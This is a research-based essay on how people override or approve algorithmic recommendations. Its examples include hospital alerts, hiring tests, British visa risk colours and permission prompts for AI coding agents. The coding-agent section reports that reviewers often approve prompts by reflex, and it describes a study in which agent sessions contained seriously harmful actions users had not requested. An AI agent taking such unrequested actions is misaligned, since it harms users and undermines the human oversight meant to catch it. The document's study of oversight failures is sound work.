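The researchers ended the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had delays in getting drugs they needed immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. An employer that looked only at approvals would still have judged the alert a great success. The hard stop may have prevented some bleeding in other patients, but the main result counted orders, so it can't show whether patients as a whole were better or worse off.

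Requiring a written explanation is milder. Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested this requirement in an 18-month trial of 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, published in 2016 as *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. The patients had respiratory infections for which guidelines advise against antibiotics.

At some practices, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic anyway had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record showed that they had given no justification. They could avoid either entry by cancelling the prescription.

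With this requirement, the prescribing rate fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, compared with a fall from 24.1% to 13.1% at the control practices. The requirement itself lowered the rate by an estimated 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.9 to 9.1). Typing the note took little time, so much of the effect may have come from expecting colleagues to read it. The trial can't separate the effect of the extra effort from that of the exposure to colleagues because it introduced both together.

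The researchers also measured how many patients who had not received antibiotics returned within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. The rate was 0.43% at the control practices. It was clearly higher in only one group, the practices that combined written justifications with emails comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of colleagues. Their rate was 1.41%, or about one more return visit per 100 patients than at the control practices. The trial does not show how many of these infections an antibiotic would have prevented.

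Requiring a justification probably did more good than harm here because the recommendation was nearly always right. Most of the prescriptions the requirement discouraged went against the guidelines, and a clinician with an unusual patient could still prescribe by typing a sentence. The hard stop also supported a recommendation that was usually right, but the exceptions were urgent and getting past the alert took too long.

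### What happens when people can adjust a recommendation

Removing the option to override is equivalent to making *k* so large that nobody would override. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) compared having no override option with free adjustment in an online experiment with 292 participants.

The participants were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. They used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test, and chose to get a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Sele and Chugunova matched the two sources so that their recommendations for each profile were almost the same. They told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average, with a typical error of 15 to 20 percentiles. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

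Participants chose the model as their adviser 66% of the time when they had to submit its recommendation unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Sele and Chugunova call this an increase in uptake, by which they mean choosing the model, not approving individual recommendations. An organisation might therefore keep overrides easy so that staff don't avoid the tool altogether.

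Adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for predictions based on the model's advice. Participants were also less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors, and tended to change them by less when they did. For example, a participant might leave a prediction of the 45th percentile alone when the true result was the 70th, but change a nearly correct 68th to the 60th. Despite this, participants who could adjust recommendations reported more confidence in their predictions.

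The experiment is a hard test of human judgement because a short profile gives a student little information to judge from. Sele and Chugunova expect the results to depend on the reviewer's expertise and access to information.

### Whether friction filters out bad overrides

A common argument for friction is that it discourages careless overrides but not important ones. On this view, an employee won't fill out the override form on a vague hunch, but will after finding clear evidence that a claim is valid.

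The threshold model supports the first half of this argument. When *A* and *O* are both 10 and *k* is 4, the form stops only the overrides where *p* is between 0.30 and 0.50, which are the ones the employee values least.

But *p* is only the employee's belief. The overrides the employee values least are the most likely to be wrong only if the employee tends to be right more often when more confident. Even then, the form reduces errors only if most of the overrides it stops are wrong.

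In the following invented example, four employees each make 100 overrides, 50 with strong confidence and 50 with weak confidence. A new form stops all the weak-confidence overrides. Stopping a correct override adds an error, and stopping a wrong one removes an error.

| Employee | Correct strong overrides | Correct weak overrides | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, but surer when right | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 20 fewer |
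| Equally accurate whether sure or unsure | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | None |
| Surer when wrong | 15 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 20 more |
| Well calibrated | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 10 more |

The first three employees are each right in 50 of their 100 overrides, yet the form helps one, harms another and makes no difference to the third. The fourth employee is the most accurate, but the form still adds errors because this employee's weak overrides, though less reliable than the strong ones, are correct 60% of the time and so are worth making.

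The form therefore works as a filter mainly for people like the first employee, who override too often but can tell their better reasons from their worse ones. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment don't fit this description well. When adjusting takes effort, people probably drop small adjustments first, and the students' adjustments tended to be smaller where the recommendation's error was larger, so friction might have stopped some of the most needed adjustments. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not vary the effort of adjusting and a small adjustment does not always signal low confidence.

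Friction can also reduce errors when it is no more likely to stop a wrong override than a right one. If an employee is right in only 40% of overrides, however confident they are, stopping 50 overrides prevents 30 errors and causes 20. The employer would get the same benefit by cancelling 50 at random. This may describe many of the bail judges whose overrides were no better than random, and improving their judgement might be a better remedy.

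Fatigue and concern for customers, as well as confidence, affect whether an employee fills in the override form. An employee at the end of a long shift may abandon an override that a rested colleague would make on the same evidence. One who cares little about customers has a low felt *A* and gives up sooner. Effort matters most in small decisions, so the form may leave customers with small claims the least protected.

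The filtering argument also depends on employees having already read the file when they decide whether to override. Friction can make reading seem not worth the effort. Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases, a wrong approval causes a loss of 10, and reading the file always reveals whether the recommendation is wrong. If overriding takes no effort, reading saves an average of 1 per case (10% of 10). If overriding takes effort equivalent to a loss of 4, catching a mistake saves only 6, so reading saves an average of 0.6. An employee who counts the effort of reading as a loss of 0.8 therefore has reason to read the file before the employer introduces the form, but not afterwards.

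That employee then stops overriding altogether. If they had read the file, they would have been certain about every wrong recommendation and willing to fill in the form to correct it. The form prevents their best overrides because it discourages them from looking for the evidence in the first place.

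## Repeated approvals and pauses meant to slow them

Even when overriding takes no effort, an employee may stop reading files because almost every recommendation turns out to be right. Software developers who use coding agents often work in these conditions. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software for a developer. It may ask permission before each command it runs or file it changes, and the developer approves or rejects each request.

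### Why checking stops being worthwhile

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful, and each harmful one would take an hour to repair. Reading a request takes ten seconds and always reveals the harm. Reading then saves an average of 18 seconds of repair per request (5/1,000 of 3,600 seconds), which is more than the ten seconds it takes. Now suppose the agent also starts asking for approval before it opens harmless files, which adds 4,000 requests. The average saving falls to 3.6 seconds per request. A developer who can't tell the requests apart without reading them will now save time by approving everything, including the five harmful requests, so the extra prompts have removed the developer's reason to check.

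Developers can keep approving requests out of habit when this calculation no longer justifies it, because someone who presses Enter automatically may not notice that the work has become riskier. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permission requests said they had become less careful with them over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One person interviewed for the study complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

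However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider access to the computer. Skimming routine requests and reading risky ones is sensible, but developers first have to notice that a request is risky.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to take single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic accepts that most of these requests are probably safe and routine, but thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve them by reflex.

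Careful users could produce the same approval rate. If 1% of requests are harmful, a developer who rejects all of those and 2% of the others approves about 97% overall. A developer who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random also approves 97%.

The approval rate also depends on the mix of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant asked permission for each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond them. Participants approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others, which works out to 73% overall. If only one request in 100 had gone beyond the tasks and participants had checked just as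 carefully, their overall approval rate would have been about 94%.

Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. The higher figure could mean that users have become more careless, that the agent makes fewer bad requests, or that the two figures cover different users. Neither figure includes actions that went ahead without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the computer).

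Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. This shows users are willing to say no, but a plan gives them more to object to. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Users can easily see a misunderstanding in a plan, but they often can't see it in a single command.

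Plans also contain more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for permission and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while a bare command on a single line, the most common prompt in commercial products, gives them the least. Some of the gap between 3% and 39% may therefore reflect what users could see rather than how carefully they looked.

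### The planted-command experiment

Researchers can measure reviewers' attention separately from the mix of requests by planting a request they know is bad. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

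Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly. But the testers let most of the dangerous commands through from the start. If they had blocked 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from their ordinary work, or seen little reason to protect a test environment.

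The decline is less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked through quickly.

Anthropic also had an interest in a poor result for human reviewers, because it published the experiment to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database was at risk. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a prompt, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often developers do so at work.

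Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained an action that an AI model graded as seriously harmful and that the user had not explicitly requested. The share was lower in flagged sessions that used the automated check, but the comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in their users or tasks. The 6.3% figure is also a poor guide to ordinary sessions because it covers only flagged ones.

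### Careful people and fewer prompts

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review approval prompts carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

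Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. These self-reports can't show that awareness makes anyone less careful, but they make it doubtful that warning people about risks is enough.

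Two other groups in Yan's experiment received fewer prompts, and neither was stricter. In one, a model allowed some actions and left ten for the participants to decide. They approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts.

The other group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and received about 11 prompts each. When the assistant asked about an action that went beyond the tasks, they approved it 67% of the time. Their "never" rules had already blocked some of these actions, so the ones they were asked about might have been more acceptable. Even with the automatic decisions included, 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks took place.

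Yan's results don't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts in ordinary work. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, but a developer may face hundreds. Some participants in the rule-setting group also joined after random assignment had ended.

### Alert fatigue in medicine

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Their software interrupts clinicians with alerts about allergies, drug interactions and doses, and a clinician who dismisses an alert and continues with the order has usually overridden a recommendation. Doctors who click through alerts therefore have a high override rate, but like developers who click through prompts and have a high approval rate, they may be pressing whichever button lets the work continue.

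*Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that clinicians overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts in one record system in 2023. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, causing clinicians to miss the occasional alert that could have prevented harm.

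But an override rate of 98%, like an approval rate of 97%, does not show the reasons for the decisions. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, because the patient is a known exception or because the risk is justified. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* notes that most studies infer fatigue from overrides and response times. Using fatigue to explain the overrides is therefore circular.

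More targeted alerts can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of those for patients who had already taken such a drug, but only 4% of the rest (37 of 949). That difference would be unlikely if clinicians were dismissing alerts without thinking. They seem to have used what they knew about the patient, although having taken a drug before doesn't prove that it is safe.

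Surveys provide more direct evidence of inattention. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the doctors surveyed admitted dismissing alerts without reading them, although 76% found alerts helpful. The study also found that prescribing did not change significantly after about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month were removed, which suggests that those alerts had interrupted doctors without influencing many of their decisions.

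### How a pause enters the reviewer's choice

Instead of sending fewer requests, a designer can make each approval slower. Extra work on rejecting lowers the approval threshold, and extra work on approving raises it. If approving carries a cost *c*, the threshold becomes

(*A* + *c* − *k*) / (*A* + *O*).

With *A* and *O* at 10, *k* at zero and *c* at 2, a reviewer has to be 60% sure, instead of 50%, that the recommendation is right before approving it. The higher threshold prevents some wrong approvals but causes some mistaken overrides, and the reviewer knows no more about the case than before.

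A compulsory wait before either decision leaves the threshold unchanged, as does asking for a reason after either decision. The wait can improve decisions only by changing what the reviewer believes. The developer who had no reason to spend ten seconds reading to save 3.6 seconds now has to wait ten seconds anyway, so reading takes no extra time. But the developer can also spend the wait looking at something else.

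### The 2021 experiment on forced thinking

Research on such pauses in AI-assisted decisions largely begins with Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They borrowed the idea of "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs are meant to interrupt snap judgements. They tested three versions:

- a 30-second wait before the AI's advice appeared;
- a requirement to answer first, with a chance to change the answer after seeing the advice;
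- a button that revealed the advice only on request.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. The AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases, and the table shows how often participants did.

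| Questions | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a wait, first answer or button |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the three forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers compared with showing the advice immediately. Participants still did much better on those questions without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell from this experiment whether waiting, answering first or asking for advice works best.

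The forcing designs did not significantly improve performance across all the questions. A rough calculation from rounded averages implies that correct answers fell from about 72% to 67% on the three-quarters of questions where the AI was right. Participants apparently resisted some good advice as well as more of the bad advice. This gives employers little reason to expect a forced pause to reduce errors overall if the system is usually right. The case for a pause is stronger when wrong approvals do more harm than mistaken overrides.

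Participants also tended to handle wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs significantly improved answers on the full task of choosing both ingredients only among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work.

### Answering first in the heart-sound trial

A later trial with medical participants found no benefit from answering before seeing the AI's answer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes the 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heart recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before each recording. The others listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and could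 change their own.

The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. During the trial, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last set, the researchers also paired sounds with visual displays from different recordings, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. The two groups did not differ overall, but in the last set, those who had answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen it first.

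The people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate in their first answers throughout, so they had not become worse at listening. In the last set, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every time a participant switched to the AI's answer, they gave up a correct one.

Switching was reasonable given what the participants had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, with unrelated errors. When the two disagree, the doctor should think there is an 86% chance the AI is right. If the AI's accuracy has actually dropped to 50%, the real chance is only 20%. Answering first lets doctors see when they disagree with the AI, but not who is mistaken. The participants seem to have doubted themselves, because their confidence before seeing the AI's answer declined even though their accuracy didn't.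 After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

The trial is too small and unusual to show that answering first is useless. A system that goes from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases is an extreme test, and everyone went through the four sets in the same order. The mismatch between sound and picture may also have affected the last set. The 13-point gap there could be misleading, but a large benefit from answering first looks unlikely under these conditions.

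### When a pause can help

The two experiments differed in what participants could check. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise an ingredient, and its list of ingredients was on the screen. Participants who used the 30 seconds to compare the list with the photograph could see that an ingredient, such as pasta, was missing from the list. In the heart-sound trial, the AI gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal", so participants could replay the recording but had no explanation to check against it.

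Many permission prompts give reviewers even less to examine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. A 30-second wait before approval is wasted unless the developer opens the file. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This may be because more careful people are more likely to read diffs, but a diff at least gives reviewers something to examine during a pause.

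Reviewers also need the skill to use that information. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test a pause, but a reviewer who can't read the image well enough to challenge a suggestion would gain little from more time.

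A pause seems more likely to help with the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, because the danger was clear from the text and the testers were professionals, but nobody appears to have tested this. A 30-second wait on each of 100 prompts would take 50 minutes, while a wait on only the three riskiest would take 90 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues recommend reserving forced thinking for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For coding agents, that requires a reliable way to identify risky requests. Developers may also turn the prompts off if the waits annoy them.

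## Risk colours and risk bands

To save pauses for the riskiest requests, a system must first sort requests by risk. Many systems do this with coloured risk bands, like the red label on the invented claims screen. A colour is quick to read, but it hides the differences between cases in the same band and exaggerates the difference between cases on either side of a cut-off.

### What happens at the cut-off

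Suppose an insurer's software recommends investigating every claim in a queue and scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the chance that it is invalid. Employees' cut-offs for how suspicious a claim must be to justify an investigation are spread evenly from 0 to 100. All they know about a claim is what the screen shows.

If the screen shows the score, 49% of employees approve an investigation at a score of 49, and 51% approve one at 51. If the screen instead shows only green for scores below 50 and red for the rest, employees have to treat every claim as average for its colour. When scores are spread evenly, that average is 25 for green claims and 75 for red ones.

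| Score | Colour | Approvals when the screen shows the score | Approvals when it shows only the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Green | 49% | 25% |
| 51 | Red | 51% | 75% |
| 95 | Red | 95% | 75% |

A two-point difference in score now changes approvals by 50 percentage points, while the next 44 points have no effect. The jump would be smaller if employees also read the file, and half as large if they gave the file as much weight as the colour.

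Risk categories can apparently cause an abrupt change in decisions at a cutoff, even without colours. Kentucky's bail judges heard risk levels by telephone, and they gave lenient bail more often just below the line between low and moderate risk than just above it, even before the law made any recommendation.

The colour can also hide whether a claim's score is above the cut-off for refusing it. The insurer that puts the cost of refusing a valid claim at 300 and of paying an invalid one at 100 wants to refuse only claims with a score above 75. An employee who sees only red can't tell which claims score above 75. Whether the employee refuses all red claims or pays them all, the insurer loses an average of 25 more per red claim than it would if the employee could see the score.

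### What a red label combines

If employees use the colour only as information, showing the score beside it should remove most of the jump, because the colour then adds no information. If a large jump remains, something else about the label is affecting them. The table lists five possible influences and a comparison that would isolate each one.

| Part of the label | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Information in the score | A plain number with no number |
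| Category boundary | The same claim, with its score of 55 on display, in "band 1" for one group and "band 2" for another |
| Implied instruction | The same band under the name "band 2" and under the name "likely refusal" |
| Colour | The words "high risk" in red and in grey |
| Attached rule | The same red label with and without a supervisor's check on payments |

Reviewers' past experience can make these comparisons harder to interpret. An employee who has spent years getting a supervisor's signature for every red claim may still expect red claims to involve extra work after the insurer drops the rule. A colour the insurer has never used, such as purple, would avoid that problem but might also lack red's association with danger.

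### Green, yellow and red job applicants

Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) that managers who often overrode a colour-coded hiring test recruited people who left their jobs sooner. They studied 15 firms that recruit for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about skills and personality, and an algorithm rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

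The ratings helped predict how long workers would stay. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. They estimate that testing increased the time workers stayed by about 25%, a valuable gain in jobs that half of workers left within 99 days. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

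A manager made an "exception" by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Some managers had more chances to do this than others, so the researchers calculated an exception rate by dividing the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager has ten green and ten yellow applicants for five jobs, and hires three greens and two yellows. Each of the two yellows got a job ahead of seven greens, which makes 14 exceptions. The maximum is 50, from hiring five yellows, so the exception rate is 28%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

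When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, the people that manager hired stayed 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only because they knew something useful about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. The managers generally didn't supervise the workers afterwards, so bad management by them is unlikely to explain the shorter stays.

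A second comparison covered applicants whom a manager had passed over but who started work in a later month. Greens in this group stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although that estimate is noisy. Passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over greens about 14% longer. Managers may still have had some useful private knowledge, since the 4% gap is smaller than the 11% gap between greens and yellows in general, as we would expect if managers picked better-than-average yellows. But that knowledge wasn't good enough to justify the typical exception.

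The researchers also found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, which might have explained why they accepted shorter stays. They had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of hires.

The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would seem to have made an exception. However, the results were similar in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely.

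The study shows the results of overriding a colour, but not whether the colour worked better than a number would have. No managers in the comparisons saw the underlying score, which might have shown that a yellow applicant had only just missed green. The colours also left managers a lot of freedom. An average group had about 260 applicants, of whom roughly 125 were green and 49 got jobs, so a manager who made no exceptions still had to choose among the greens without help from the test.

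### What each colour triggered in British visa decisions

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red before an officer decided them. David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined it in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020). The colour depended on the total points an application received for nationality, for immigration abuses linked to similar applicants over the previous 12 months, and for details such as age, occupation and travel history.

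The colour affected how much time an officer had, which checks they made and what records they kept. The next table gives figures for visit visas at the Croydon office from an earlier report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017).

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official meaning | Low risk | Medium risk, with "potential for refusal" | High risk, with "a greater likelihood of refusal" |
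| Decisions expected per officer per day | 75 | 35 | 25 |
| Extra checks, such as calling an employer | Fewer | More | More |
| Copies of documents to keep after a grant | None | Relevant ones | Relevant ones |
| Applications, January–February 2017 | 13,560 | 3,662 | 6,421 |
| Share refused | 3.64% | 18.92% | 51.41% |

In a working day of seven and a half hours, these targets allow six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Officers also needed a manager's agreement before granting a red application. Bolt's 2020 report describes the same requirement for refusing a green application if there had been no extra checks or adverse information.

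In practice, the Home Office's risk colours worked much like recommendations, although the department told inspectors that a colour only indicated risk and did not mean that an officer should grant or refuse a visa. Its definition of red mentioned refusal, and under its rules, granting a red application was a departure that needed a manager's agreement.

The threshold model shows how much the need for a manager's agreement could matter. Suppose the officer gives each kind of mistake a weight of 10 and getting a manager's agreement a weight of 4. The officer then grants a green application if the applicant has at least a 30% chance of qualifying, but grants a red one only if the chance is above 70%. An applicant with a 50% chance gets a visa if the application is green and a refusal if it is red, even if the colour doesn't affect what the officer believes.

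### Whether officers followed the colours

The refusal rates don't show how much the colours influenced officers. If the tool was good at identifying applicants who didn't qualify, officers would have refused red applications more often than green ones even without seeing the colours. Officers also spent longer on red applications, which gave them more chance to find problems.

Some evidence suggests that officers exercised judgement. They granted almost half of the red visit applications in Croydon. In the same two months, they granted 72.22% of red applications for settlement, which allows people to live in Britain permanently, but only 62.5% of amber ones. But the report gives no totals for settlement, so these percentages could come from as few as 18 red and eight amber applications.

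Bolt was more concerned about green applications. In 2017 he warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing view and neglect evidence against it. An officer who has six minutes to assess an application labelled green has little reason to look for problems. By 2019, officers were granting 99.5% of green visitor applications from Africa and 55% of red ones. Bolt was confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications, but less sure that they assessed every green one on its merits.

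The 99.5% figure could also mean that the tool was very good at finding safe applicants. Independently checking a random sample of green applications would have helped to settle this, but the mandatory checks mostly covered decisions that went against the colour. Officers in Croydon made more than 3,600 such decisions on visit applications in January and February 2017, or about 18 per working day for each of the five managers. That left managers little time to look for mistakes in decisions that agreed with the colour. When inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to defend them.

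A mishap could have provided a better test of the colours' influence. Croydon staff told inspectors that temporarily deleting one question had turned some normally green applications amber, which created extra work. Bolt does not report whether these applications were refused more often than similar ones that had stayed green. That comparison would have measured the combined effect of the amber label and the extra checks.

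### When past refusals affect later ratings

A rating tool can create evidence for its own ratings. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally likely to qualify, but the tool rates one country's applicants red and the other's green. Officers examine red applications more closely and need a manager's agreement to grant them, so they refuse 20% of red applications and 4% of green ones. If the next version of the tool counts past refusals as a sign of risk, the 16-point gap will seem to justify the original ratings.

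The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, made this argument when it and the campaign group Foxglove brought a legal challenge to the streaming tool. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* quotes the charity's claim that "biased enforcement and visa statistics" kept certain countries on a list of suspect nationalities. The two groups also argued that the tool discriminated by race.

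The risk of such a loop was real, but its size is unknown. Internal guidance from 2017 listed "issue rates" and "previous refusals" among the tool's "building blocks". Bolt does not explain how either affected the score, and "previous refusals" may have meant an applicant's own history rather than a country's.

Even an applicant's own history can include a mistake that affects later decisions. Bolt's 2017 report describes a delivery driver living in Israel who applied for a visa for a five-day trip that his employer had offered to pay for. The employer confirmed the details, but an officer refused the visa, partly because the driver had supplied too little evidence about his finances. The Home Office reversed the decision after inspectors questioned it, but the driver had already missed the trip. His employer would no longer pay for one, so the Home Office refused him again. Bolt warned that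 the refusal on his record might count against him in future.

Officers' decisions can also help correct a tool. In 2018, an internal review found that officers had granted 65% of red applications from India and 88% of amber ones, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". If the Home Office then labelled fewer applicants red, the officers' grants would have reduced the tool's errors. But this works only if officers judge red applications on their merits, because decisions that simply follow the colour make a bad rating look accurate.

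No court ruled on the alleged loop, because the Home Office dropped the tool first. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that government lawyers agreed on 3 August to stop using it "pending a redesign". Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reports that the decision took effect on 7 August.

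The replacement used two categories and no colours. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, explains that an application counted as "non-complex" if it met at least three of four conditions:

- the applicant had visited the UK or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries, in the last five years;
- the trip would cost the applicant no more than 10% of their annual income;
- the applicant or their sponsor had been in work for the past two years;
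- the visit would last less than a month.

Junior officers decided the non-complex applications, and more senior ones decided the rest. The new categories dropped the words "high risk" and the colour red but kept the cut-off. An applicant who planned to spend 11% of their income could still be put in a different category from one who planned to spend 9%. In October 2021, the Home Office also brought back a list of nationalities that could face closer examination. *An inspection of overstayers*, which covers March to October 2025, reports that the Home Office was still using a version of this system and maintained that it was not a decision-making tool.

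### Colours, words and numbers

American courts display similar risks in different ways. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, notes that some tools give judges a category such as "high", others a rank on a scale such as 1 to 10, and others a probability. Comparing courts wouldn't show which format works best, because the courts also differ in their judges, defendants and laws. The hiring study and the visa inspections can't separate the effect of a band's colour from the effect of its category, because they don't compare the same band with and without colour.

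An experiment on colour would need to measure how often employees refuse claims separately from how often they decide correctly. Suppose employees review 50 valid and 50 invalid claims, all labelled "high risk". With grey labels, they refuse ten of the valid claims and 30 of the invalid ones. With red labels, they refuse 15 and 35. The red labels lead to ten more refusals, but the number of correct decisions is still 70, so the colour has made employees stricter without helping them tell valid claims from invalid ones.

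The display may also change how reviewers justify decisions they would have made anyway. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used risk scores selectively to justify harsher conditions. He also cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, while 79% said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. So at least 16% of judges often decided as the tool recommended without often agreeing with its scores. Some of them may have had other reasons for those decisions, and some may have treated the score as an instruction.

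### The case for bands

Risk bands save officers time. At Croydon's target rates, the visit applications from January and February 2017 would take about 540 officer-days, compared with about 945 if every application got as much time as a red one. Whether this saving is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes officers make when they hurry through green applications.

Bands also make training easier. New officers in Croydon started with green applications while experienced colleagues checked all their work, then gradually moved on to amber and red ones. With only scores, managers would still have to choose a cut-off for beginners' cases.

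A senior Home Office manager told Bolt that the tool also made decisions more consistent. The manager thought that relying on staff with local knowledge could embed bad habits, and that other offices couldn't use what those staff knew. The tool made the same information available to everyone. Some officers replied that it was "dumbing down" their work. A shared tool can also spread one mistake to every office, whereas officers working independently would make different mistakes.

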